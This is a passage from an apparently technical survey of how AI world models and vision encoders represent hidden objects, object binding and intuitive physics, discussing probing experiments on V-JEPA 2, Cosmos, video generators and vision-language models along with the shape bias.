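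General rankings also can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts. Alibaba (2026), whose older Qwen models did poorly on ConservationBench, announced in August that its new Qwen3.8-Max was second in Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers users prefer. But users rarely ask about the same scene twice with one coin added, which would help expose a shortcut. BabyVision has no matched controls either, but they would be easy to add to its tangled-line puzzles by redrawing one crossing so that the cup's line leads to a different bin. A model that followed the line would then change its answer, but one that relied on what such puzzles usually look like would have no basis for doing so.

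## Hidden objects and the reliability of world models

Suppose a robot watches someone drop a toy into a box and close the lid, and then has to bring the toy to the kitchen. The closed box looks the same on camera whether or not the toy is inside, so the robot can plan sensibly only if its world model retains the information that the toy went in.

A planner like the one in *LeWorldModel* works by trial and error inside the model. The program encodes the current camera frame and a picture of the goal, such as the toy on the kitchen table. It then makes up many sequences of actions, and for each one the world model predicts, step by step, the embedding of the scene that would result. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, makes new ones like them, and repeats. If ẑ_H is the predicted embedding after the last step and z_g is the embedding of the goal picture, the planner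 looks for the actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

If the model predicts that the box will be empty when it opens, carrying the box to the kitchen does not bring the predicted outcome any closer to the goal. The robot also carries out only the first few actions of a plan before it takes a new frame and plans again. That frame shows only the closed box, so information about the toy has to come from earlier frames or a separate memory.

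*PhiJEPA* (2026) tested how hiding an object affected a planner that had to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulation. The planner succeeded 80% of the time when the block was visible and 33% when it was covered. Success rose to 59% when a predictor filled in the covered region. A cruder method, copying the embedding of the nearest visible patch, raised it to 55%.

Current robot-control models do very badly with hidden objects. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in simulated homes. In one task, two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The mugs then drop, hiding the ball, and the robot has to lift the mug that covers it. No model succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and none ever got an object out of a closed container. A planner with full access to the simulator succeeded every time. Guru and colleagues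 attribute the mug result to the models' inability to use earlier observations. That can't be the full explanation, because a robot that forgot where the ball was but could reliably lift a mug would have chosen the right one about half the time.

### Last seen here, or carried along?

Suppose a robot sees someone put a toy in a box and close the lid. While the toy is in view, the robot only has to track it. To find the toy reliably after the lid closes, the robot has to represent it as being inside the box and moving with it. If the robot only remembers where it last saw the toy, it can find the toy as long as the box stays put, but it will look in the wrong room if someone carries the box to the bedroom.

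Jedlicki, Dieudonné and Yang (2026), in *OCC4M*, wrote these rules into a robot's memory by hand. The program stores the position of every object it detects. If it stops detecting an object, it keeps the last position. If the object disappears beneath a nearby cover, the program links the two and then uses the cover's position as the object's. A language model reads this memory as text and chooses what the robot should reach for.

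In one of their tasks, the robot has to put a red cube where a green cube used to be, so the green cube's last position is the right answer. In another, someone shuffles identical covers and the robot has to pick the one hiding a red cube, which is usually no longer where it was last seen. The memory system chose correctly 100% of the time in the first task and 88% in the second. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which received all the recorded frames instead, scored 100% and 74%.

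In another version of the test, the robot's base moved 30 cm after the green cube vanished, and Gemini had to mark the cube's last position in the current picture. It was right 6% of the time, with a median error of 28.8 cm, close to the distance the robot had moved. Gemini seems to have remembered where the cube was in the picture instead of where it was in the room.

These tasks assume that the robot saw where the object went. If it didn't, it has to consider several places the object might be and how likely each one is, which is why *SCOUT* (2026) describes planning around hidden objects as classically a problem of planning over beliefs. A world model that produces a single prediction can't represent these possibilities. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) trains a model to predict several futures and steers the planner towards regions where those predictions differ, which raised success by up to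 22% over LeWorldModel.

### The belief probe

A network such as V-JEPA 2 has no list of objects to inspect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, first showed it films of magic tricks, including coins that vanish from a closed hand. Its prediction error followed the amount of motion in the film and was unrelated to the moments people found surprising. The model may have had no expectation about the coin, or prediction error may have been a poor way to detect one. So they looked at what the predictor produces for the hidden region. They call their method a *belief probe*, although its main measurement compares distances without training a classifier.

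1. *Two worlds.* A program draws a ball rolling along a row at constant speed. Halfway through the video, the ball either keeps rolling ("present") or vanishes ("absent"). The two videos are identical up to that moment, and afterwards they differ only in the strip along which the ball rolls.
2. *Hiding the strip.* The encoder receives a clip that starts four frames before that moment. From then on, the researchers withhold the strip and leave the rest of the picture visible.
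3. *The guess.* The predictor, with its weights frozen, fills in the embeddings of the missing blocks, as it did in training.
4. *The comparison.* The encoder processes both complete videos, which gives two reference embeddings for the place where the ball should be. The researchers check which of them the guess is closer to, for every pair of frames, or every 0.27 seconds.

They repeated this in 60 scenes, with balls of four sizes and up to four other moving objects. The main score is the share of scenes in which the guess is closer to "present". A second measure gives the size of the difference. If ẑ is the guess and z_present and z_absent are the references, then

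e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Suppose again that an embedding has three numbers. The reference with the ball is (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the reference without it is (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), and the predictor's guess is (0.4, 0.5, 0.7). The distance from the guess to "absent" is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The distance to "present" is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. The references themselves are 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0 apart, so

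e = (0.6 − 1.0) / 1.0 = −0.4

and this scene counts as "absent". A perfect prediction of the ball would give e = 1, and a perfect prediction of the empty strip would give −1.

The test also needs a control in which the program never draws a ball. Such a clip contains no evidence of a ball, so every "present" verdict must come from a bias in the measurement. The control also shows what a model without memory would score. That score should be near zero rather than 50%, because a model that retains no information about the ball fills the gap with background, which is closer to "absent".

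### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

The table gives the share of "present" verdicts for ViT-H, the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models that Xie and Alanwar tested. The last row shows what a program would score if it repeated the last view of a stationary ball.

| Hidden in the strip | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Control: no ball, same region | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
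| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Control: no ball, same region | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, last view repeated | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

The figure for the moving ball fell from 92% to 0% in a single step of 0.27 seconds. The smallest model fell from 58% to 0% and the largest from 98% to 17%, so increasing model size didn't solve the problem. ViT-H partly retained the stationary ball, but from half a second on it did worse than a frozen picture would have.

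The fall from 92% to 0% makes the change look bigger than it was. The average of e went from +0.014 to −0.030, while the control was at −0.094. The guess had moved just across the midpoint, and a trace of the ball remained detectable in it for the rest of the clip, almost three and a half seconds. Whether this counts as remembering depends on what the rest of the system can do with a trace. A planner that compares whole predictions with a goal would be using a prediction closer to an empty strip. The planner would also need the information for much longer. In a task from *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026), a robot closes a drawer, puts an apple on a plate at another counter and returns to open the same drawer, typically about 35 seconds later.

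The failure in these scenes came from the predictor rather than the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder's embeddings detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, but the encoder received the complete video, so this shows only that it can recognise a ball in plain view. In a more informative second experiment, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away. For the remaining 3.5 seconds, the probe could still tell from the embeddings of the closed box whether there was a ball inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it could combine the closed box with the earlier frames. The predictor had access to the same earlier frames but made little use of them. Its guess was closer to "ball" in 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in none when the box opened after two seconds.

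The test may be unfair, because V-JEPA 2 receives only about a tenth of each video during training but here received everything except the strip. With so much visible, it may be easier to fill a gap from the background right next to it than from what happened earlier. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid 90% of the surroundings as well, and let the ball roll in view for 2.1 seconds before it reached the hidden region. ViT-H now kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with 87% to 100% "present" verdicts. The other two model sizes still lost it almost at once.

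So ViT-H has some competence that the main test didn't reveal. But a robot's camera normally shows most of the room, so in that respect the main test, where the model did badly, is closer to the conditions a planner would work in.

### Cosmos and the ball that left

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts each piece of a video from the pieces before it. This let Xie and Alanwar compare the probabilities it assigned to a box containing a ball and to an empty box at the moment the box was opened. They measured the difference in nats, a unit for the logarithm of a probability, and subtracted the model's result in a control.

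Cosmos kept track of a hidden ball when its box stayed put but lost it when the box moved. In the control for this test, a ball rolls out of the picture as the box closes, so the video shows a ball but gives no reason to predict one in the box. Against this control, Cosmos scored +20.7 nats for the stationary box and −2.7 nats for the moving box, which is not reliably different from zero. A weaker control, in which the box had never contained a ball, gave +20.1 nats for the moving box after about a second, but that score might only reflect a prediction that there would be a ball somewhere in the scene. The test used 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on.

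### Things that change out of sight

A planner also needs a world model in which hidden things keep changing. If a robot turns its back on a filling sink, it should expect more water when it looks again. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested video generators on 225 tasks of this kind. The generator had to start a process, such as water pouring into a glass, then block the view, turn off the light or swing the camera away, and finally show the scene again. Veo 3 succeeded 8.7% of the time, Sora 2 Pro 8.1% and Genie 3 never. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro could depict the processes, since they continued them about 85% of the time when the view stayed clear. With the view blocked, that rate fell below 20%. The videos were judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and vision-language models also make mistakes about physical changes, but the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain such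 a large fall.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 generators. When the camera turned away from an event and then back, the generators tended to resume the event where it had left off. Making the Wan generator about ten times larger slightly lowered its score on this test, from 0.66 to 0.62.

### Training on boxes

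How a predictor treats hidden objects depends on which parts of the video are hidden during training. Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-H predictor further on real video, often hiding a region from some moment until the end of the clip. It then retained a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one for the whole clip. When they added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last visible, 77% of the predictor's guesses at 0.8 seconds were closest to that world and only 18% to the one where the ball rolls on. The predictor had learned to predict that hidden objects stay where they were last visible. Further training of the smallest model with V-JEPA's usual masks had nearly the opposite effect. That model retained a moving ball for over a second but mostly lost a stationary one. Neither kind of further training was aimed at containers.

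They then trained the ViT-H predictor for 3,000 steps to predict what was inside a box, using drawn scenes in which a ball enters the box and the box later opens. In the test with a moving box, the share of "present" verdicts after half a second rose from 5% to 100%. It stayed at 100% when the box was closed for almost three seconds, and both controls stayed at zero. The same program drew both the training and test scenes, so a high score was to be expected. The predictor scored 85% to 97% when the backgrounds came from real video.

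Its score on IntPhys, the simpler of the two benchmarks of possible and impossible videos, rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether learning about containers had improved its grasp of physics, Xie and Alanwar trained other predictors on similar scenes without making them predict the contents of an opened box.

| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 0–17% |
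| Guess what is in the opened box | 93.3% | 100% |
| Objects move, no box guessing | 94.3% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves, no box guessing | 93.8% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 0–30% |

Of the three control predictors, which were never trained to predict what was in a box, two gained slightly more on IntPhys than the predictor that was. The third, trained on objects that jumped about at random, still gained about half as much (4.5 points), presumably from adapting to the look of drawn scenes. The controls also ranked differently when Xie and Alanwar used a different scoring rule, and container training made no difference on the harder IntPhys 2. A higher IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model will remember what is in a box.

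These results all come from a narrow set of scenes, with one drawing program, one row and one speed. When a real hand closed around a coin that the researchers had drawn onto the video, even the encoder retained little information about the coin, and a probe could detect it with only 56% to 59% accuracy. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans a robot arm's movements, or any model with a separate memory. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the same encoder but a different predictor, so it may retain more or less information about hidden objects.

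### WROP

In September 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues published *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, which tried the same idea on a much larger scale. Their WROP project consists of 150 scene generators built in the animation program Blender. In the ninety about permanence, objects pass behind something, a screen covers them, or a container hides them and may move. In the other sixty, which are about solidity, an object is blocked, loses its support, or hits another object. Each generator produced 10,000 training clips with different colours, lighting and arrangements, for a total of 1.5 million.

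Zhang and colleagues used clips from these generators to train a video model called PWM-WROP, starting from NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano. They then tested it and 13 other models on 300 clips, two from each generator. Each model received the first half of a clip and a text description, and had to generate what comes next. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which models had made them.

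PWM-WROP came third, with 1680 points on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 shared first place with 1724. The difference is too small to matter, since the raters made only about 50 comparisons per model and the margins of error overlap widely. PWM-WROP led Grok Imagine, the next-best model that continues a clip from its last frame, by about 220 points, which corresponds to winning 78% of direct comparisons. It achieved these results with much lower-resolution pictures than its competitors.

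In one exam scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes half a turn. PWM-WROP lifted the cup that was now at the back and showed the ball there. Seedance 2.5, a strong commercial model that came fourth, turned the table correctly but lifted the cup at the front and showed the ball there. A model would make this error if it kept the ball's position from before the turn and ignored the cup that carried it.

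It is hard to say how much of PWM-WROP's success comes from the training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models also differ in architecture. The comparison didn't include Cosmos3-Nano, so there is no score from before the training. Raters also had to weigh permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the description. Some competing models can only repaint the clip they receive, which makes it hard for them to show anything that happens after it ends.

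### A concept or a habit?

PWM-WROP trained on clips from the same 150 generators that produced the test, so it had seen the same kinds of scene before, though not the individual clips. None of the other models had trained on these kinds of scene. PWM-WROP may have learned that objects persist, or only how each kind of scene ends. It ranked first when a screen covered a group of objects, third with containers and eighth with collisions. These ranks are rough because each category had so few comparisons, but they don't suggest that training gave the model one general concept of a solid, lasting object.

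Some predictors kept track of a stationary ball when only background was in view but lost track of it when it was in a box, which suggests the same thing. This alone doesn't prove that they lack a human kind of concept. As Guru and colleagues note, Baillargeon treats hiding behind something, under something and inside something as different categories of event in infants' reasoning, so infants may not have a single all-purpose concept either.

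A better test is whether the model changes its prediction when the facts change. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on clips of real hands, some with a coin on the palm before the hand closed and some without. It then predicted a coin in 75% of test clips where the coin was still in the hand, and in all the clips where the coin had been removed just before the hand closed. The predictor had learned to expect a coin if the hand had held one earlier. When the researchers added clips of coins being removed to the training data, mixed in some box scenes and trained the encoder too, the model stopped making this mistake on unseen clips from the same collection, although only three of these showed a removal. On hands from magic tricks, the improved model predicted a coin 56% of the time when it was there and about 40% of the time when it had been removed. Its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well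 below chance.

The obvious experiment for WROP would be to train a model without turntables and then test it on them. Another useful test would put a toy in a box with a hole in the bottom, because a model with a concept of containment should predict that the toy will stay behind when someone lifts the box.

A habit may be enough for planning in a warehouse where a robot handles the same bins all day. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that a real robot with a learned memory won 75% of its shell games, which is useful whether or not the robot could also track an object hidden in a drawer. Elsewhere, a habit replaces one kind of error with another. A robot whose model loses track of a toy hidden in a box might put something heavy on the box, because it predicts that nothing will break. If the model instead always predicts that the toy is in the box, the robot might keep opening it after a child has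 taken the toy out.

A general concept would also make the robot much easier to check. If the model represented objects as moving with their container until they come out, tests with a few cups and drawers would give some evidence about how it handles bags and pockets. If it had only learned a habit for particular containers, a developer would have to test bags and pockets as well.

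## Finding objects and physics inside the network

Researchers who can examine a network's internal activity can check directly whether it has a general concept of a container or a set of separate habits. If the concept is general, the same internal state would represent "toy inside" for both a cup and a bag, and the model's predictions would depend on that state. Internal evidence can also show where a failure occurs. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the encoder retained information about a ball in a box, but the predictor then lost it.

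### Decodable and used

Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from a network's activity. The network *uses* that information only if it affects the output. Similarly, the temperature of a car's exhaust pipe shows how hard the engine is working, but cooling the pipe wouldn't slow the car.

Researchers have several ways to check what a probe has found. Because a probe may compute some of the information itself, they fit it to an untrained network and see how much it can extract there. They can also delete the information from the trained network and see whether its behaviour gets worse, but this is weak evidence because almost any damage makes a network worse. The strongest test is to change the information to a different value, because that yields a specific prediction. If a researcher alters the network's internal state so that it represents a ball on the right instead of the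 left, the model should predict a ball on the right, and its predictions about the rest of the scene should not change.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) ran this test on networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of each other's pieces and flip them to their own colour. The networks received only lists of moves, but a probe could read the whole board from their activity. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe read one piece as the opposite colour, and checked whether the predicted next moves fitted the altered board. They also used simplified rules, and a toy world of two moving discs that the network received as a single row of pixels.

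| What the network learned | Probe's reading (1 = perfect) | Effect of the edit (−1 = none, +1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement rule, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 |
| Two moving discs | 0.872 | −0.10 |

The probe's score does not predict which edit will work. In the third row, a piece's square always determines its colour, so a probe can read the board perfectly even from an untrained network. In the disc world, the edit moved the probe's reading to exactly the new position, but the predicted picture hardly changed.

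Even when an edit fails, the network may still use the information in a form that the probe missed. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a map in the opposite direction, from the positions of the discs to the network's internal state. When they overwrote the state with the map's output, the predicted picture did change, with a score of +0.59. The map seems to have worked by writing a rough version of the next picture into the network, rather than by setting anything like a variable for position.

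### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose a network has one detector each for red, blue, squares and circles. A picture of a red square and a blue circle turns on all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the pictures apart, the network must also solve the *binding problem* of representing which colour goes with which shape.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure a network's solution in bits. If the two pictures are equally likely, it takes one bit to say which is which, and the list of features supplies none of it. In general, let O say which objects are in the picture and let Z be the network's embedding of it. The binding information in the embedding is

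I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects beforehand and H(O | Z) is what remains once the embedding is known. A probe's errors provide an estimate of the remainder. A bad probe leaves more uncertainty than a good one, so the method can underestimate what the embedding contains.

The researchers made pictures of 18 coloured shapes drawn from 64 possible combinations, with an uncertainty of 39.9 bits. They gave these to DINOv2-Large, an image encoder that produces one embedding for each small patch of a picture and another that summarises the whole. Their best probes recovered 36.8 bits (92%) from the patch embeddings but only 19.4 bits (49%) from the summary. Probes could tell which colours and shapes were present about equally well from either, so the summary kept the features but lost much of the information about which ones belonged together. This loss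 matters more for CLIP, which compares captions with a summary of the picture, than for question-answering VLMs, which generally receive the patch embeddings.

Before a network can bind "red" to "square", it has to work out which patches make up the square. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, a different group from the one behind CoreCognition, trained a probe to say whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. If x and y are the patches' embeddings, the probe computes

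σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where W₁, W₂ and b are fitted to examples and σ turns the result into a probability. The important part is that the probe multiplies the embeddings. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for every patch of one car and −1 for every patch of another. The product of two patches' numbers is then +1 if they come from the same car and −1 if they don't. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same car and 0 for different cars, so no single cut-off on the sum could separate the cases. From the middle layers on, the multiplying probe did better than one that added.

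| Encoder | What it learned to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching embeddings to different views of a picture | 90.2% |
| Supervised network | Name the main object in a picture | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing pixels | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6% |

All four encoders are vision transformers of similar design, so the differences probably come mostly from training. Training an encoder to fill in pixels produced the weakest result. VideoMAE, which did poorly on the early tests of surprise, was trained on the video version of this task.

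A network could get many pairs right by recognising that one patch shows a car and the other a boat. To check this, the researchers made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe distinguished the individual cars, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed the individual objects, though this result comes from only one picture.

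Li's group also shuffled the part of the embedding that the probe relies on among the patches of each picture, to test what happens without that information. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and one for labelling pixels by category fell from 44.1 to 39.2. The researchers had retrained the programs that produce these outlines and labels, so the scores are weak evidence of how DINOv2 itself uses the information. The rise in DINOv2's error on its own training task, from 0.618 to 0.675, is better evidence. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance on other tasks.

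### How the patches get their object

Encoders use unbroken outlines as one cue to tell objects apart. In *I Walk the Line* (2026), Tartaglini and Lepori showed seven encoders pictures of two identical blobs, so a probe could not use colour or texture to work out which blob a patch came from. Rotating or rearranging the patches broke up the outlines but kept the contents. The probes became less accurate but stayed far above chance, so the encoders must also rely on other cues, such as how close patches are to each other.

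The researchers traced the effect to particular *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that pass information between patches. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, passed more information between neighbouring patches when a line ran smoothly from one into the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often reduced the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

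These encoders work on still pictures, so they can't use shared motion, the cue that Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds relied on. An encoder and an infant may therefore pick out the same objects using different cues, and their results should differ where outline and motion conflict.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2024, puts the objects in an image into words. When the model had to describe the one object missing from a caption, its activity first reflected the object's position, most strongly around layer 19, and then its colour and shape a few layers later. This suggested that the model uses position as an index to find the object before retrieving its colour and shape.

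To test the idea, the researchers showed the model four objects in a grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They had already computed the average difference between the internal codes for any two positions. They added this difference to the patches of one object and subtracted it from those of another, which swapped the objects' indices without changing the codes for colour and shape. If the model looks up colours by position, it should then name the other object's colour. In the layers where the lookup seemed to happen, the swap was 93% to 99% effective, depending on the positions. The result shows that the model uses the index, because changing the index changed the model's answer.

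The same index explains some of the models' mistakes. Models mix up objects more often when the objects share colours and shapes, and the position codes were weaker in such pictures. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak codes with average codes from easier pictures.

| Objects in the picture | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
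| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak codes are a large part of the problem but not all of it. Nobody knows yet why shared features weaken the codes. The experiments cover only one model and simple coloured shapes.

### Physics a third of the way in

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained a separate probe on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to tell physically possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probes were near chance in the early layers and jumped to about 85–95% accuracy around a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show one reliably.

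To find out what changes at that depth, the researchers made short videos of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could decode its direction reliably only from about the depth where they could also detect impossible videos.

The network might work out which way an object is moving and then use that direction to judge whether the motion is possible. Some cognitive scientists think people have an intuitive *physics engine*, like the one in a video game, which keeps a few variables for each object and uses them to answer every physical question. Such an engine would use the same direction variable to report a ball's path and to notice that the ball had reversed behind a screen.

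Joseph and colleagues therefore compared the parts of the embedding that the two kinds of probe relied on. Each set of probes picks out certain directions in the embedding space. At 0° two directions are the same, and at 90° a change along one has no effect on the other. From the layer where the ball's direction became readable until near the output, the average angle between the sets was 69° to 75°. The sets overlapped by 7–13%, as much as two random sets of the same size would. Two other findings also fit badly with an engine. The network represented acceleration as early as velocity, although an engine would be expected to calculate acceleration from changes in velocity. The ball's direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions. Changing one of them left a probe's reading more than 80° from the intended direction, while changing all of them brought it within half a degree.

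All this counts against a compact set of shared variables, but the angle is weaker evidence than it looks. A ball that reverses behind a screen is impossible whether it was first going left or right. Even a real physics engine would need a separate signal for impossible events, and there is no reason for that signal to resemble the one for "moving left". A more direct test would reverse the network's code for direction halfway through a normal video and check whether the plausibility probe then classifies the video as impossible.

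The two abilities depend partly on the same attention heads. When the researchers stopped the heads at this depth from connecting patches close together in space and time, the direction score fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 62%. Recognition of objects in still pictures barely changed. When they blocked only connections between nearby moments, accuracy on impossible videos fell to 52%, about chance, but the direction score stayed at 0.83. The network can therefore lose the ability to spot impossible events while keeping most of its information about direction.

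The decline towards the output affects how well predictors detect impossible videos. V-JEPA 2's predictor normally works from the encoder's final layer. When Joseph's team trained new predictors on each layer of the smallest encoder, those trained on the middle layers detected impossible videos best.

### Steering a plausibility verdict

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) set out to show that such a signal can control a model's judgement. Alam trained a plausibility probe on the fifth layer of VideoMAE-base, a small network, and then added a scaled copy of the probe's weights to the network's activity. This raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.6 to 1.0, while subtracting the weights lowered it to 0.

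The test scored the edited embedding with the same probe whose weights were used to edit it, so it would succeed with any probe on any network, even one that didn't use the information. The example probe, with weights 2, −1 and 0, gave the embedding (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) a score of −0.3, or "no ball". Adding a fifth of the weights, (0.4, −0.2, 0), gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), which scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, or "ball".

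Alam also reports that steering had no effect from the sixth layer onwards, and concludes that the physics is located in the fifth layer and earlier. But the probe reads layer five, so changes in later layers couldn't have affected it. The probe was only 70% accurate, and it did just as well on the first layer, so it may have picked up something simpler than physics. A convincing experiment, which Alam names as a next step, would check whether steering changes the pixels that VideoMAE fills in.

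### What video generators represent

Video generators often make videos in which objects vanish or pass through each other. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the generators' networks nevertheless represent the difference between possible and impossible events. A *diffusion model* makes a video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To see how such a model represents an existing clip, the researchers ran the steps backwards, from the clip to noise, and trained probes on the network's activity along the way.

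Probes of the generator WAN-1.3B classified an average of 81% of the videos in IntPhys and InfLevel correctly across its layers, compared with 71% for a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Averaging over layers is a slightly odd way to compare these networks, because physics appears only partway through them. WAN's best layer reached 89%, which is within the range that Joseph's team found in V-JEPA 2. Probes found no information about plausibility in the compressed videos that WAN receives, so the network must have computed it itself, even though its training never required it to predict the future.

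Scores were much lower on IntPhys 2, which has longer disappearances and moving cameras. Probes on every network, including V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, scored between roughly 55% and 68%, depending on the principle tested. These probes learned from labelled examples, which a test of surprise doesn't provide. Either the networks contain little of the relevant information or the probes can't extract it. The second is possible because the researchers averaged the activity over all patches before probing, which may discard information about which feature belonged to which object.

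According to the paper's subtitle, these models "know more than they show". But the probes classified clips from the benchmarks, not the models' own faulty films. Detecting that a ball has vanished from a finished clip is a different task from making a film in which it doesn't vanish. Supporting the subtitle would require showing that a probe classifies the generator's own films as impossible when a ball vanishes in them.

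Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time during generation and again used a probe to measure how much less plausible the film became. In WAN, noise reduced plausibility most in the early layers, although probes read plausibility best about three-quarters of the way through the network. Noise in an early layer disrupts every later layer too, so this doesn't prove that physics is decided early. But a developer who wants to correct the physics can't assume that the most readable layer is the right one to change.

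### Looking for an object concept

Evidence of a human object concept would be an internal state that belongs to one individual thing, stays with it when it moves or disappears from view, and affects what the model predicts. The middle layers of image encoders seem to contain states that belong to individual objects. Qwen also uses a position index that is separate from an object's colour and shape, but position is a poor label for something that moves. If video models index objects in the same way, we would expect them to lose track of a ball when the box containing it moves, as Cosmos did. No experiment has yet tested whether position indexing explains that failure.

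Probe training also has a small-scale version of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. If the ball stays in the box in every training clip, a probe for "ball in the box" may track an internal state that represents only "a ball went in earlier".

Training might make the right state easier to find. Brodjian's group reasoned that a network needs to keep only as much of the past as it uses to predict what comes next. With a fixed viewpoint, it can predict by shifting the last few pictures along, without representing where the discs are. The researchers therefore trained a network whose internal state was set before it received the viewpoint for the next picture. In a version of the disc world with eight pixels, the score for editing the discs' positions along a linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain was smaller with 128 pixels, and it vanished when the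 network had access to the earlier pictures while drawing. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a great deal of video, much of it presumably with a moving camera, but its predictor has access to every visible block as it fills a gap, so it may never have needed to represent where anything was.

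## Object kinds and judgements of similarity

Following an object and knowing what kind of thing it is are separate abilities. A person can follow a distant speck across the sky without knowing whether it is a bird or a drone, and can recognise a dog in a photograph without knowing which dog it is. The ten-month-olds who watched the duck and the shoe relied on their ability to follow objects. DINOv2's later layers, where a probe tended to merge several red cars, seem better suited to recognising kinds than to following individual objects.

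A kind such as cup or dog is useful because it lets people predict things they have not yet observed. Someone who recognises a cup expects it to hold coffee, and someone who recognises a dog expects it to move by itself. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the 1980s that even young children base such predictions more on an object's kind than on how it looks. Tests of naming and similarity measure whether models and people agree on which things are cups, but not whether they agree on what cups do.

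### The shape bias

Suppose an experimenter shows a three-year-old a blue wooden object bent into a U, calls it a "dax", then holds up a large red U made of wire and a straight piece of the same blue wood and asks which one is also a dax. Children tend to choose the U. Like adults, they extend a new word to things of the same shape and give less weight to colour, texture and size. Psychologists call this tendency the *shape bias*, and Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described it in 1988.

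Unlike people, image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. Researchers test this with pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. A network that answers "elephant" is relying on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders still mostly relied on texture on these pictures, but encoders whose training included language shifted markedly towards shape. This makes sense if objects with the same name usually have similar shapes, because representing outlines would then be more useful to a network that has to match pictures with words.

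Tür and her colleagues tested five vision-language models for the shape bias, including GPT-4o mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. They used an image generator to make pictures of 30 invented objects, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 familiar things. Every object got a made-up name, so a chair might be called a "blomwich". The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by shifting its colours further or removing another part each time. A model received the original with its name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 of these pairs.

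The models' ratings mostly stayed close to 7 when only the colour or size changed, and fell to between 1 and 2 when enough parts were missing. People's ratings also fell most steeply when parts appeared or disappeared. A step that removes a leg may change a picture more than a step that shifts its colour, so the steeper fall alone is weak evidence for a shape bias. The models' agreement with people is more informative because both rated the same pictures. The rank correlation between people and models ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change.

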